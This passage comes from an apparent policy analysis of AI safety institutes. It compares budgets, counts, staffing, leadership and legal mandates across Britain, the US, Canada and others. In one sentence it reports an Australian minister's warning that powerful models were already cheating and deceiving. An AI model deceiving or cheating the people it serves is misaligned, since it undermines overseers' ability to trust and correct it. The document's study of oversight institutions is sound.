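| FY2026, with half of the loan | £63 million ($84 million) | $15 million | 5.6 to 1 |
| Per million of public spending | £47 | $1.40 | 34 to 1 |

These ratios all compare one institute with another. Counting all $55 million for NIST's AI work would shrink Britain's FY2026 lead to 1.5 to 1, though much of that money has little to do with severe risks. Some relevant American work also takes place outside NIST. For example, the Center for AI Policy praised Biden's FY2025 request partly because it included $37 million for the agency responsible for nuclear weapons.

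The gap in FY2027 will depend on UK AISI's annual budget and CAISI's appropriation, both still undecided. If Britain spreads the extra £120 million of October 2026 over four years, UK AISI will have £90 million a year, or about $120 million. That would be 4 times CAISI's budget if Congress grants the full request, 8 times under the House bill and 12 times if the appropriation stays at $10 million.

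### The $850 million claim

The Institute for Progress states that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same fraction of its total government budget to testing AI as Britain does. The calculation is

parity = British institute's budget ÷ British total × American total

The think tank's text does not give the totals, and they make a great deal of difference. With £63 million for the British institute and round totals for 2025, the results are:

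| British total | American total | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| All public spending, £1.35 trillion | Federal spending, $7 trillion | About $330 million |
| All public spending, £1.35 trillion | Spending at all levels, $11 trillion | About $510 million |
| Departments' day-to-day budgets, £520 billion | Federal spending, $7 trillion | About $850 million |
| All departmental budgets, £650 billion | Federal spending set by annual appropriations, $1.8 trillion | About $170 million |

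Of the pairs of totals tried, only the third reproduces the think tank's figure of $850 million, although untried pairs might too. If the think tank used that pair, it overstated the amount needed to match Britain's share of spending. Departments' day-to-day budgets in Britain leave out state pensions, most benefits and debt interest, while the American total includes the equivalents, so the British share looks too large. Comparing all public spending in both countries is fairer, because Britain's total includes schools and policing, which American states and localities mostly pay for. That comparison gives about $510 million, still 51 times the appropriation.

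CAISI does not necessarily need anything like $510 million, because testing a model for its ability to help make a biological weapon costs about the same in a large country as in a small one. The unscaled ratio is therefore the better guide to what each institute can do. Scaled figures are more informative about priorities, but they will always make a large country look neglectful of work whose cost doesn't grow with the country's size. The think tank estimates that CAISI needs $84 million, which is a tenth of the think tank's parity figure and almost exactly what Britain spends. The match with British spending is weak confirmation of the estimate, because the think tank checked its staffing assumptions against UK AISI.

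### Whether flat money means flat influence

CAISI's appropriation was the same under Trump in FY2026 as under Biden in FY2024. Congress sets appropriations, so this doesn't show that the change of president made no difference to the experts' standing. Presidents' budget requests are better evidence of what they want. Biden asked for a large increase in NIST's AI funding. Trump first proposed a deep cut to NIST research, then a year later asked for CAISI's budget to more than double. Despite these different requests, Congress appropriated $10 million a year, at least until FY2027.

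CAISI would probably have kept its $10 million in FY2026 even if no AI expert had spoken up for it. Congress also rejected most of the cuts that Trump had proposed for other science agencies, according to Federal Budget IQ. Still, supporters of the institute had lobbied for its funding while the administration was trying to shrink NIST, so keeping the money could have been the kind of invisible success that Dür described.

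CAISI's position changed considerably under the same appropriation. By November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that working closer to the president could give CAISI more prominence, and perhaps more money. Its $10 million budget is consistent with either a rise or a fall in its influence.

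## Institute budgets and numbers in other countries

Canada's AI Safety Institute began with about C$10 million a year (roughly $7 million), which is less than CAISI gets. It is one of the few bodies outside Britain and the United States with an annual budget. Elsewhere, governments often announce sums without making clear what period they cover, and several built their institutes out of existing agencies.

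| Body | Founding date | Budget and period | Origin of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years from 2024/25; C$50 million more in 2026, period not established | New, spent largely through existing research bodies |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | ¥380 million in the supplementary budget for 2024/25 | New supplement for a unit inside an existing agency |
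| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | June 2022; AI safety role from May 2024 | S$50 million in 2022 to set up the centre | Existing centre |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Not established | Unit inside a state research institute |
| France: INESIA | January 2025 | Not established | Network of existing agencies |
| India: AI Safety Institute | January 2025 | Not established | Network of universities and laboratories under the national AI programme |
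| China: AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | Not established | Association of existing institutes |
| European Union: AI Office | Early 2024; AI safety role from May 2024 | €46.5 million to set up the office | Moved from existing budgets |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Early 2026 | A$29.9 million to set up the institute, period not established | New commitment |
| Germany: AI Safety and Security Institute | August 2026 | Not established | Two existing agencies |

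"Not established" marks a missing figure, which is different from a budget of zero.

Despite their size, the European and Singaporean sums are poor indicators of concern about severe risks. The Centre for Future Generations notes that the AI Office, which also enforces the EU's AI Act, has to balance safety against promoting innovation. Singapore made its grant in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, so the experts' 2023 campaign cannot have caused it. The think tank could not tell how much of the grant was left when the Singaporean centre took on its new role.

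Japan placed its institute inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency. Slides from Japan's Cabinet Office compare the institute's supplementary budget of ¥380 million (about $2.5 million) with an initial British budget of about ¥20 billion, more than 50 times as much. The real gap is smaller because the British budget covered two years and the Japanese figure leaves out whatever the host agency pays for, including staff who divide their time between the agency and the institute.

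Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* reports that an Australian Senate committee heard the country's new institute would have a fraction of the funding of similar bodies abroad. That is certainly true compared with Britain. But if the budget covers four years, as Australian budgets usually do, the institute will have about A$7.5 million ($5 million) a year, which is half of what Congress allows CAISI and about 70 per cent of what Canada first planned.

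### Canada's budget per year and per head

The spending table in the Government of Canada's *Budget 2024* (2024) has a line for "Safe and Responsible Use of AI" but no separate line for the institute. The AI line shows C$11 million in 2024/25, C$17 million in 2025/26 and C$10 million in each of the next three years. Someone who took this line for the institute's budget would think its funding rose in the second year and then fell sharply.

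Neither happened, because the line covers other things too. As the budget text reproduced by Librarianship.ca shows, it includes C$5.1 million in 2025/26 for an office that was to enforce a planned AI law, and a further item of C$3.5 million. If that item also falls in the first two years, C$19.4 million of their C$28 million is left for the institute. Allowing for rounding, this matches a flat C$10 million a year. With a population of about 41.5 million, the sum per head is

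C$50 million ÷ 5 years ÷ 41.5 million people = C$0.24 a year

or about 17 American cents. On the same basis Britain's planned £60 million a year comes to about $1.15 per head and CAISI's $10 million to 3 cents. Canada therefore planned to spend less than the United States in total but nearly six times as much per person. For testing capacity, the total is again the better guide.

In June 2026, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the department that houses the institute, published a national AI strategy with another C$50 million for the institute. Spread over five years, this would double the institute's annual budget to C$20 million, or 48 Canadian cents per person. If the institute had to spend the money by the end of the original plan in 2028/29, it would have nearly C$27 million a year.

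Planned money also takes time to reach researchers. The government gave C$27 million of the first C$50 million to CIFAR, a research organisation, to run a grant programme. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million in 2025, whereas an even split over five years would have been C$5.4 million a year. New grant programmes often start slowly, so the shortfall is weak evidence about the government's commitment.

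Much of the research CIFAR funded had little to do with catastrophe. The programme's directors planned to start with known and emerging risks and leave existential risk for later (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). The first projects included a tool for detecting disinformation campaigns and safeguards for companion chatbots. AI ethics researchers could claim these projects as their own success. But the institute also signed a C$1 million partnership with UK AISI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2025, *Question Period Note*). The sum was 2 per cent of the institute's initial budget.

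Canada promised its largest sum for work on severe risks to LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop a new kind of AI model. *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?* (Yoon, 2026) reports that Canada promised C$150 million in September 2026 and that Germany added €100 million. The Canadian grant is three times the institute's initial budget. A comparison limited to institutes would omit this funding, which is better evidence of expert influence than the institute is, because two governments promised it to one of the best-known catastrophic-risk experts for a project of his own.

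### Bodies without a budget line

Germany's institute has no visible budget. The National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create it, and the government announced it on 31 August. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026) describes it as a "virtual" institution for now, drawing on people and equipment at the Federal Office for Information Security and the Federal Network Agency. Those agencies already pay the salaries, so the government could open the institute without asking parliament for a new budget heading. The institute's permanent legal form, its financial freedom and the limits of its task were still undecided.

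France and India also linked existing laboratories and agencies, and China's association is similar. Each member of such a network pays for its own work, so coordination is the only cost that clearly belongs to the institute.

The best budget figure for an institute housed in a larger organisation is the amount its host spends on AI testing that it would not have spent without the institute. Hosts rarely publish this figure. Until they do, a comparison should leave the budget cell empty, exclude the institute from any average or ranking by budget, and record separately that it exists. Entering zero would be wrong because the institute's staff do real work, and entering the host's whole budget would be worse because most of it pays for other work.

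Money moved from existing budgets is ambiguous evidence of influence. New money generally needs a finance ministry's consent, so it is stronger evidence of support. But an agency that pays for AI testing out of a fixed budget has to give up something else, which can also show a strong preference.

### Counting the institutes

Counting institutes avoids the problem of missing budgets. The table below includes Britain and the United States and dates each body from when it opened or took on the role. The American institute appears under 2024, as in the Japanese slides, though the Biden administration announced it in November 2023.

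| Period | New bodies | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | Britain | 1 |
| First half of 2024 | United States, Japan, European Union, Singapore | 5 |
| Second half of 2024 | Canada, South Korea | 7 |
| First half of 2025 | France, India, China | 10 |
| Second half of 2025 | None | 10 |
| First half of 2026 | Australia | 11 |
| Second half of 2026 | Germany | 12 |

The count kept rising after 2023, with eleven of the twelve bodies opening after that year and five opening after 2024. However, a running total falls only when a government closes an institute, and governments have preferred to rename them. The total would therefore have held steady through 2025 even if every government had lost interest. The number of new bodies in each period is more sensitive to changes in interest. The most opened in the first half of 2024, and none opened for about a year after February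 2025.

The result also depends on what counts as an institute. If we exclude both existing offices that took on the role and networks of existing bodies, the European Union, Singapore, France, India, China and Germany drop out, leaving Britain, the United States, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia. All but Australia's had opened by the end of 2024, so most of the growth since then has come from existing offices and networks, the cheapest kind of institute.

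Many of the institutes founded later had also been promised earlier. In May 2024 ten national governments and the European Union signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which praised the creation of such institutes and set out a shared ambition for a network. Ten of the twelve bodies in the table belong to signatories, and the other two belong to India and China, which did not sign. In an interview published by the Australian government, Tim Ayres, the minister responsible for Australia's institute, described it as something his country had signed up to in Seoul. If institutes are dated by when they were promised, Australia's and Germany's date from 2024.

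That probably goes too far in the other direction. The statement did not oblige anyone to found an institute, and Italy signed it but did not join the network. Australia and Germany could have done nothing, as governments often do after signing summit texts, but they acted on it in 2025 and 2026.

### Persuasion or imitation

The dozen governments that set up institutes may have copied Britain and the United States, partly to join the international network, rather than each weighing the experts' case and accepting it. If so, the spread of institutes is weaker evidence of expert influence.

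There is plenty of evidence of copying. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, reported in April 2024 that Canada was following the other two countries. The Japanese slides trace Japan's institute to the same models and argue for strengthening it so that Japan can lead in making international rules. Pralle and colleagues note that German officials took inspiration from UK AISI. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the British government, said that other countries had created institutes "in UK AISI's image" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), though a British minister has an interest in presenting the institute as influential.

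The wish to join the network explains less about why governments created institutes. Australia became a member in November 2024 and opened its institute more than a year later, so a government did not need an institute to join. India and China created institutes without belonging to the network. An institute may still give a member more influence, which is close to Japan's argument.

The two explanations lead to different expectations about spending. A government that mainly wants to keep up with its allies can found a small body with existing staff and no increase in budget, while one that believes the warnings should go on to spend more, and to spend it on severe risks. Canada looked like the first kind of government in 2024, when its budget was flat and it gave grants for work on disinformation. It looked more like the second in 2026, when it doubled its commitment to the institute and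 funded LawZero. Bengio had argued for such spending throughout, and in the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) he called for substantial investment in safety research.

Events may have mattered as much as either. Germany's National Security Council seems to have been thinking mainly of the cybersecurity problems that advanced models were creating. In July 2026 Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, warned that powerful models were already cheating and deceiving (Weatherall, 2026, *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*). The experts make the same argument, but by then it was also in the news.

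If the experts persuaded Britain and other countries copied Britain, the experts had some indirect influence on those countries too. But the twelve bodies would then represent one or two successes that spread, and counting them as twelve would exaggerate the evidence. Comparative researchers use the term Galton's problem for cases that copy one another and so are not independent observations. On present evidence, imitation best explains why so many institutes appeared in 2024 and why they look alike, while persuasion, helped by events, better explains the Canadian and German funding of 2026.

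### The network and its new name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, justified the change on the grounds that the science of testing had to keep pace with the technology. It also called public trust vital to AI adoption and did not mention catastrophic risk.

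MLex's *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* described the network's new name as part of a trend. Britain and the United States had renamed their institutes earlier that year, and in 2026 NIST removed "Safety" from the name of its consortium of outside organisations and shifted the consortium's focus towards innovation and adoption. These changes may be a sign that the experts are losing influence.

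The name may have changed simply because the old title no longer described the membership. By December 2025 at least four members were represented by bodies that were not called safety institutes: Britain's AI Security Institute, CAISI, the EU AI Office and France's INESIA, whose name refers to evaluation and security. Canada, Japan and Singapore kept the word "safety", and Australia and Germany chose it for new institutes in 2026.

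The appeal to adoption had a precedent in the Seoul statement of 2024, which called safety a key element of responsible innovation. That statement also mentioned monitoring harms and sharing information about the risks of particular models, which are closer to what the catastrophic-risk experts wanted than a common method of measurement is. The new name suggests that measurement was what members could agree on. Governments need reliable tests whether they are worried about loss of control or want companies to trust the products they buy.

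The network's later work fits this reading. In July 2026 the same ten members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how outside testers can choose benchmarks, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. Canada's institute also published an essay arguing that evaluators should be open about their methods but withhold details that could help someone build chemical or biological weapons. The members chose AI agents as their next priority, which matters both to businesses and to people worried about systems acting outside human control.

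## Headcounts and who holds the posts

A government can do little with money for testing AI models until it has hired people who can do the work, and AI companies are trying to hire the same people. UK AISI and its predecessors grew from one frontier AI researcher in June 2023 to about 200 staff in mid-2026. Figures for CAISI and the EU AI Office are much less complete.

| Body | Date | Technical staff | All staff |
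|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and predecessors | June 2023 | 1 | Not established |
| | Later in 2023 | 14 | Not established |
| | February 2024 | 23 | Not established |
| | May 2024 | More than 30 | Not established |
| | Mid-2026 | More than 100 | About 200 |
| CAISI | 2026 | Not established | Not established |
| EU AI Office | May 2024 | Not established | More than 140 planned |

The figure of 14 comes from a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament about the Frontier AI Taskforce. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, reported 23 technical researchers and a target of 50 to 60 by the end of that year. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* put the number above 30 in May. DSIT's annual report, published in July 2026, gives more than 100 "technical staff", which may be a wider category than researchers. The total of about 200 comes from the AI Security Institute's job advertisement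 *Director AISI*.

In February 2024 a minister also told Parliament that roughly 200 officials worked on AI, according to Parallel Parliament. That number covered the department's whole AI policy directorate as well as the institute. Comparing it with the 2026 figure of 200 would suggest that the institute had not grown, although its technical staff had more than quadrupled.

The European total has a similar problem, since it would certainly overstate the number of people working on severe risks. In May 2024, the European Commission set out plans for an AI Office with more than 140 staff in five units. One unit dealt with AI safety, and the others with regulation, robotics, innovation and the use of AI for social good. An even split would have given the safety unit about 28 people, but the real division may be quite different.

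### What the money buys in people

CAISI's budget gives a rough idea of its size. At the Institute for Progress estimate of about $350,000 a year for a technical post, the centre's $10 million appropriation would cover

$10 million ÷ $350,000 ≈ 28 people

if it bought nothing else. Adding the think tank's allowances for overheads, contracts and computing raises the cost per post to about $454,000 and lowers the number to 22. With half of the technology loan included, CAISI could afford about 33.

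These are estimates of how many staff CAISI can pay for, and the number of people working there may be higher. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offers guest researcher arrangements as well as federal jobs, and the Institute for Progress suggests borrowing staff from other agencies without reimbursing those agencies for their salaries. A headcount would include these people, though they would add very little to the budget.

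British figures provide a check on the cost per post. UK AISI's budget of about £63 million, divided among 200 staff, comes to £315,000 each, or roughly $420,000. This is close to the American estimate of $454,000, but partly by luck, because British public salaries are lower while the institute's budget also covers research grants. The institute says it also has priority access to public supercomputers, and it probably does not pay their full cost.

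The two sets of figures differ more on the mix of staff. The Institute for Progress says its ratio of one support post to every six to ten others is similar to UK AISI's, yet nearly half of UK AISI's staff are not technical. Some of the gap arises because the think tank counts policy specialists separately from support staff. But if CAISI had UK AISI's mix, only about 11 of the 22 posts it can afford would be technical.

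### Why a headcount can mislead

Pay limits affect whom an institute can hire as well as how many. The American estimate assumes a salary at the top of the ordinary federal scale, and the Institute for Progress expects NIST to need special pay powers for senior researchers. In Britain, a mid-2026 job advertisement from the AI Security Institute, *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, describes pay and retention as top priorities for the institute's leaders. An institute with limited pay can reach a staffing target by hiring junior people, and its headcount will be the same as if it had hired leading researchers.

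Low pay may also affect who joins an institute. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits UK AISI with attracting top technical talent despite paying less than companies. People who accept a pay cut to study AI risk are probably more worried about it than those who don't. A pay limit could therefore leave an institute with fewer staff but a larger share of catastrophic-risk experts.

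The British government relaxed its hiring rules. AI specialists expect about a week between applying and starting work, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). From 2024 the commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, worked with the institute on a way to fill some posts without open competition. Such an exemption costs almost nothing, so it does not show up in a budget, but it is decent evidence that ministers and officials wanted the posts filled quickly.

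The exemption required the jobs to be temporary. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people who joined the institute under these approvals, with dates between April and October 2025, all on 24-month terms. None is on secondment (on loan from another employer), whereas all 18 people listed for other programmes are. The institute's recruits are thus more firmly attached to government than the secondees, but they will all have left by late 2027 unless their terms are extended.

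Advertised jobs are a poor guide to vacancies. The AI Security Institute listed eight openings on its recruitment page, but at least four only invited expressions of interest, so they may not correspond to empty posts.

Staff may also do work that has little to do with catastrophe. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's focus areas as AI adoption at home, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Testing models for dangerous abilities fits under some of these, but someone who tracks Chinese competition full time would add as much to the headcount as someone who tests for biological weapons risks.

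### Who leads the British institute

The backgrounds of senior officials are a second indicator, since a government that accepts the experts' case might be expected to put some of them in charge. The top posts at UK AISI have changed as follows.

| Post | Autumn 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Ian Hogarth, technology investor | Ian Hogarth, when the institute last listed its leaders before August |
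| Vice-chair | Matt Clifford, technology investor | Jade Leung, AI governance specialist, formerly at OpenAI |
| Director | Ollie Ilott, civil servant | Henry de Zoete, political adviser and entrepreneur |
| Second director | None | Nate Burnikell, civil servant |

By main occupation, two of the three leaders in 2023 came from industry and one from the civil service. In 2026 there were four leaders, one each from industry, risk research, political advice and the civil service. The share from risk research rose from zero to a quarter, and no leader came from intelligence in either year.

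The whole of that rise comes from Jade Leung's appointment as vice-chair of the AI Security Institute. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she gave up two full-time jobs, as the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, for personal reasons. The experts therefore gained a post at the top of the table above while one of them was probably spending less time in government.

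The result also depends on how one classifies people. Hogarth is an investor by occupation but signed the pause letter, so a count based on beliefs would include him among the catastrophic-risk experts in both years. Leung would count as industry if she were classified by her job at OpenAI. De Zoete is even harder to classify. He worked for the Conservative minister Michael Gove and was digital director of the Vote Leave campaign (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). But he also led the preparations for the Bletchley summit, helped set up the institute, and later advised an AI governance programme at Oxford (Oxford Martin School, *Henry de Zoete*). A Labour government chose him even though he had advised Sunak, which suggests that his experience with AI mattered more than his party.

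A short biography can leave out much of an official's experience. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) describes Burnikell's decade in various departments, which makes him look like an outsider from the civil service. His official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, adds that he was head of safety in the original taskforce and later ran the institute's research unit. He spent three years in that work, so "civil servant" describes only part of his background.

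The result also depends on which dates are compared. In August 2025 Ilott was promoted to interim director general for AI at the science department, and Adam Beaumont, chief AI officer of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him. MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* interpreted this as a step towards security and away from safety. Ten months later Beaumont returned to GCHQ and de Zoete took over. Comparing 2023 with late 2025 would show that an intelligence official had taken charge of the institute, but comparing it with late 2026 would leave out Beaumont's tenure.

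Intelligence officials were close to the institute from the start. The taskforce's advisory board of September 2023 had seven members. Two were AI researchers who had warned of catastrophic risks, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, and three were national security officials, including the head of GCHQ. The others were Clifford and a doctor. The institute's later description of the board, as national security and machine learning leaders "such as Yoshua Bengio", names too few people for a similar count.

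Below the top posts, Geoffrey Irving and the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield joined in early 2024 and were still leading the research two years later. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) recruited Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on social harms, in October 2023, but techUK's *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024) noted that she had left by February 2024. Her departure would have lowered the headcount by only one, but it probably had a larger effect on the balance between catastrophic risks and present-day harms.

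In mid-2026 the institute planned to have two equal leaders, a director for policy, security and operations and a chief research officer for the science. That November, de Zoete and the chief strategy officer, Burnikell, signed a letter to the prime minister as the institute's directors (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Neither is a scientist by background, although the plan had seemed to guarantee that one of the two leaders would be.

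### Departures from the American centre

Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, resigned after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, according to Goo (2025), in *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair*. In February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs imminently, and that the cuts would leave the institute "gutted". The warning was plausible because probationary employees are mostly recent hires, and an institute barely a year old would have had many of them. But the report described expected dismissals, and the number of people who actually left is not established, so a staffing series can record a likely fall in early 2025 but not its size.

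In April 2026 the administration appointed Collin Burns, who had come from Anthropic and was known for research on how weak AI systems might supervise stronger ones, but he left within a week. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of American reporting, cites Washington Post sources who said officials forced him out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. If so, the episode is poor evidence that the government rejected catastrophic-risk experts as such, because someone had been willing to give one of them the top job and he lost it over a dispute with a company.

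Chris Fall, his successor, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned on 20 July after about three months, and CAISI gave no reason (Collins, 2026, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head while continuing to run NIST (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CAISI had a permanent director for less than half the time between the beginning of April and early November, although an organisation chart would have shown somebody in charge for most of that period.

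Fall and Ilott each left the top job at his institute, so they would be counted the same way in a simple tally of departures. But Ilott may have gained influence by leaving, because he went to a more senior post whose duties included overseeing UK AISI. Brigit Goebelbecker, a senior strategist at UK AISI, was due to leave in October 2026 to run a charity that works on cooperation among AI systems (Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*). Her move took her experience out of government but kept it in the field.

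### Combining number, seniority and service

Hogarth tried an early alternative to headcounts. His reports added up the years of frontier AI experience that the taskforce's researchers brought with them, and the total rose from 50 to 150 in seven weeks in autumn 2023. This gives more weight to experienced recruits, but it measures what they did before they joined. In Haas's theory experts matter partly because they stay in office, so a better measure would count their service in government:

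weighted service = sum of (seniority weight × years served) for everyone now in post

Each additional person raises the score, and a senior person raises it faster. When someone leaves, their accumulated years no longer count, so an institute that keeps refilling the same posts will have a steady headcount but a low score.

Public data allow a partial trial on the 15 temporary appointments at UK AISI. The list puts all 15 in the pay band for civil service directors, including several software engineers whom the institute presumably could not have hired for less. Job titles are therefore a better guide to seniority here. The calculation below gives a weight of 2 to anyone whose title contains "head", "lead", "chief" or "manager", and 1 to everyone else. It treats the date the commission learned of each appointment as the start date, and runs to 30 November 2026.

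| Group | People | Years served | Weight | Weighted service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, leads, chiefs and managers | 9 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Other specialists | 6 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 15 | 20 | | 32 |

If the same 15 people had all arrived three months ago, the headcount would be the same but the score would be 6. The score of 32 is a maximum because it is calculated as if nobody left early. If the institute doesn't extend the two-year terms, the score will peak at about 40 in early April 2027, when the first terms end, and then fall.

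The weights are arbitrary, so anyone using the measure should fix them before looking at the results and also publish the unweighted figure of 20 years. The 15 are also a small and unusually senior part of a staff of about 200. To score the whole institute, the government would have to publish start dates and grades for all current staff, which it could do without naming them.

The measure would be even more informative if it included the share of each job that concerns severe risks, but titles seldom reveal this. Only one of the 15 titles, head of alignment, mentions such a subject. Twelve describe functions such as testing or software engineering, and the other two refer to effects on society but are ambiguous. One of those two belongs to Shahar Avin, a data scientist for "societal resilience" who had previously worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

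## Legal mandates, from ministerial announcement to statute

Skilled staff can test only the models that developers let them examine, unless the law entitles them to more. The experts of 2023 therefore asked for legal authority as well as money. Mandates differ in what they allow a public body to do and in how easily they can be revoked.

### A scale of mandate strength

The scale below ranks mandates mainly by who would have to act to end them.

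| Score | Form of mandate | What it takes to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No body exists | Not applicable |
| 1 | Ministerial announcement | Another announcement |
| 2 | Executive order | A president's signature |
| 3 | Instruction in a spending law | Nothing; it lapses after the fiscal year unless the legislature renews it |
| 4 | Founding statute | A new statute |
| 5 | Statute with power to demand information and impose penalties | A new statute, or a decision not to use the power |

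A body gets the score of its strongest mandate in force on a given date. Powers count only if the body holds them or its parent exercises them through it.

It is debatable whether a spending instruction should rank above an executive order. The instruction needs a legislature's consent, but it lasts only a year, and American legislators often put such instructions in an explanatory statement that agencies follow by custom. So far, the American record supports ranking the spending instruction higher. Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months, from 30 October 2023 to 20 January 2025, whereas Congress has maintained its $10 million instruction for three fiscal years.

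The scale also combines durability and power, which do not always go together. In Executive Order 14110, Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers of the largest models report their safety-test results to the government. The order gave the government power to demand information, but the next president could revoke it immediately. The scale counts it as an executive order.

### Britain: an institute without a statute

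UK AISI has had the weakest kind of legal mandate since Sunak announced it. It has no founding statute and is legally part of a government department, so ministers were able to rename it in 2025 and move it to the Cabinet Office in 2026 without asking Parliament. When de Zoete and Burnikell published their letter to the prime minister in November 2026, the institute's website still listed it as part of the science department, which Burnham had decided in July to abolish.

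The institute tests models by agreement with their developers. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by members of the House of Commons, this does not guarantee that the institute will see new models before release or hear about incidents. It also does not guarantee any action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

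Peter Kyle, then science secretary, told Parliament on 24 February 2025 that the institute's new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" (Kyle 2025, *AI Security Institute*). He said its main work included chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Freedom of speech, bias and discrimination were not part of that main work, he said, because other parts of his department dealt with them.

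Kyle's claim of continuity is only partly right. When Sunak's government launched the institute in November 2023, it listed bias and misinformation among the harms the institute would examine. But Rumman Chowdhury, the institute's expert on social harms, had left a year before Kyle's statement, so Kyle may have been describing the team as it already was by then.

The catastrophic-risk experts lost little from the change. Their main subjects stayed in the remit, and Kyle cited Bengio's warning that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. In September 2026 the AI minister, Narayan, still described the institute's purpose as including work with developers on "security and alignment before models are released" (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). AI ethics researchers had more reason to complain. Recording the renaming as a defeat for "AI safety"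 in general would wrongly attribute the ethics researchers' loss to the catastrophic-risk experts. The experts' main loss was probably that they had to compete for staff with work on fraud and child abuse, which are grave crimes but not catastrophes of the kind they warn about.

### The British bill that kept receding

Labour had promised to write the institute's access to models into law. Kyle said in February 2024, while in opposition, that a Labour government would legally require companies to share information about their testing, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. The party then planned a narrow bill requiring developers of large language models to submit them to the institute. Tech Monitor reported that ministers had delayed this in favour of a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

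The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the government's legislative programme, did not include the broader AI bill either (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). According to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026), one of the 37 bills ministers announced would let businesses test AI products under temporarily relaxed rules, roughly the opposite of what the experts had asked for.

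Ministers returned to legislation after the security incidents of that summer. On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the government would explore using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with loss of control and the reporting of near misses. The bill protects essential services such as hospitals and utilities. The same day, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that the government could not rely solely on companies to assess the risks of their own systems. Four days earlier, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, had described the government as struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

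The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical commentary for UnHerd, describes broad powers to inspect AI companies, test their models, make them run their own tests and penalise those that refuse. A foreign developer could come under the law if, for example, a British energy company used its model. But Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government would still need to consult industry and pass secondary legislation.

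Even if Parliament passes this amendment, UK AISI will move up the scale only if ministers give it a role in using the powers. According to Smith, the law would also cover a developer because an essential service depended on its model, whereas the experts had wanted governments to regulate models according to how dangerous they were, including models that a company had built but not yet sold.

In its report of 18 November, the Commons committee still found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Several of the ten gaps it identified match what Bengio and colleagues had requested three years earlier:

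| Request in 2023 | Gap that the committee found in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Deep access to advanced models for outside auditors | No statutory powers for access to models, and no independent verification of safety claims |
| Burden of proof on developers | No requirement for evidence of safety before release |
| Readiness to license or halt development | No power to restrict or halt deployment |

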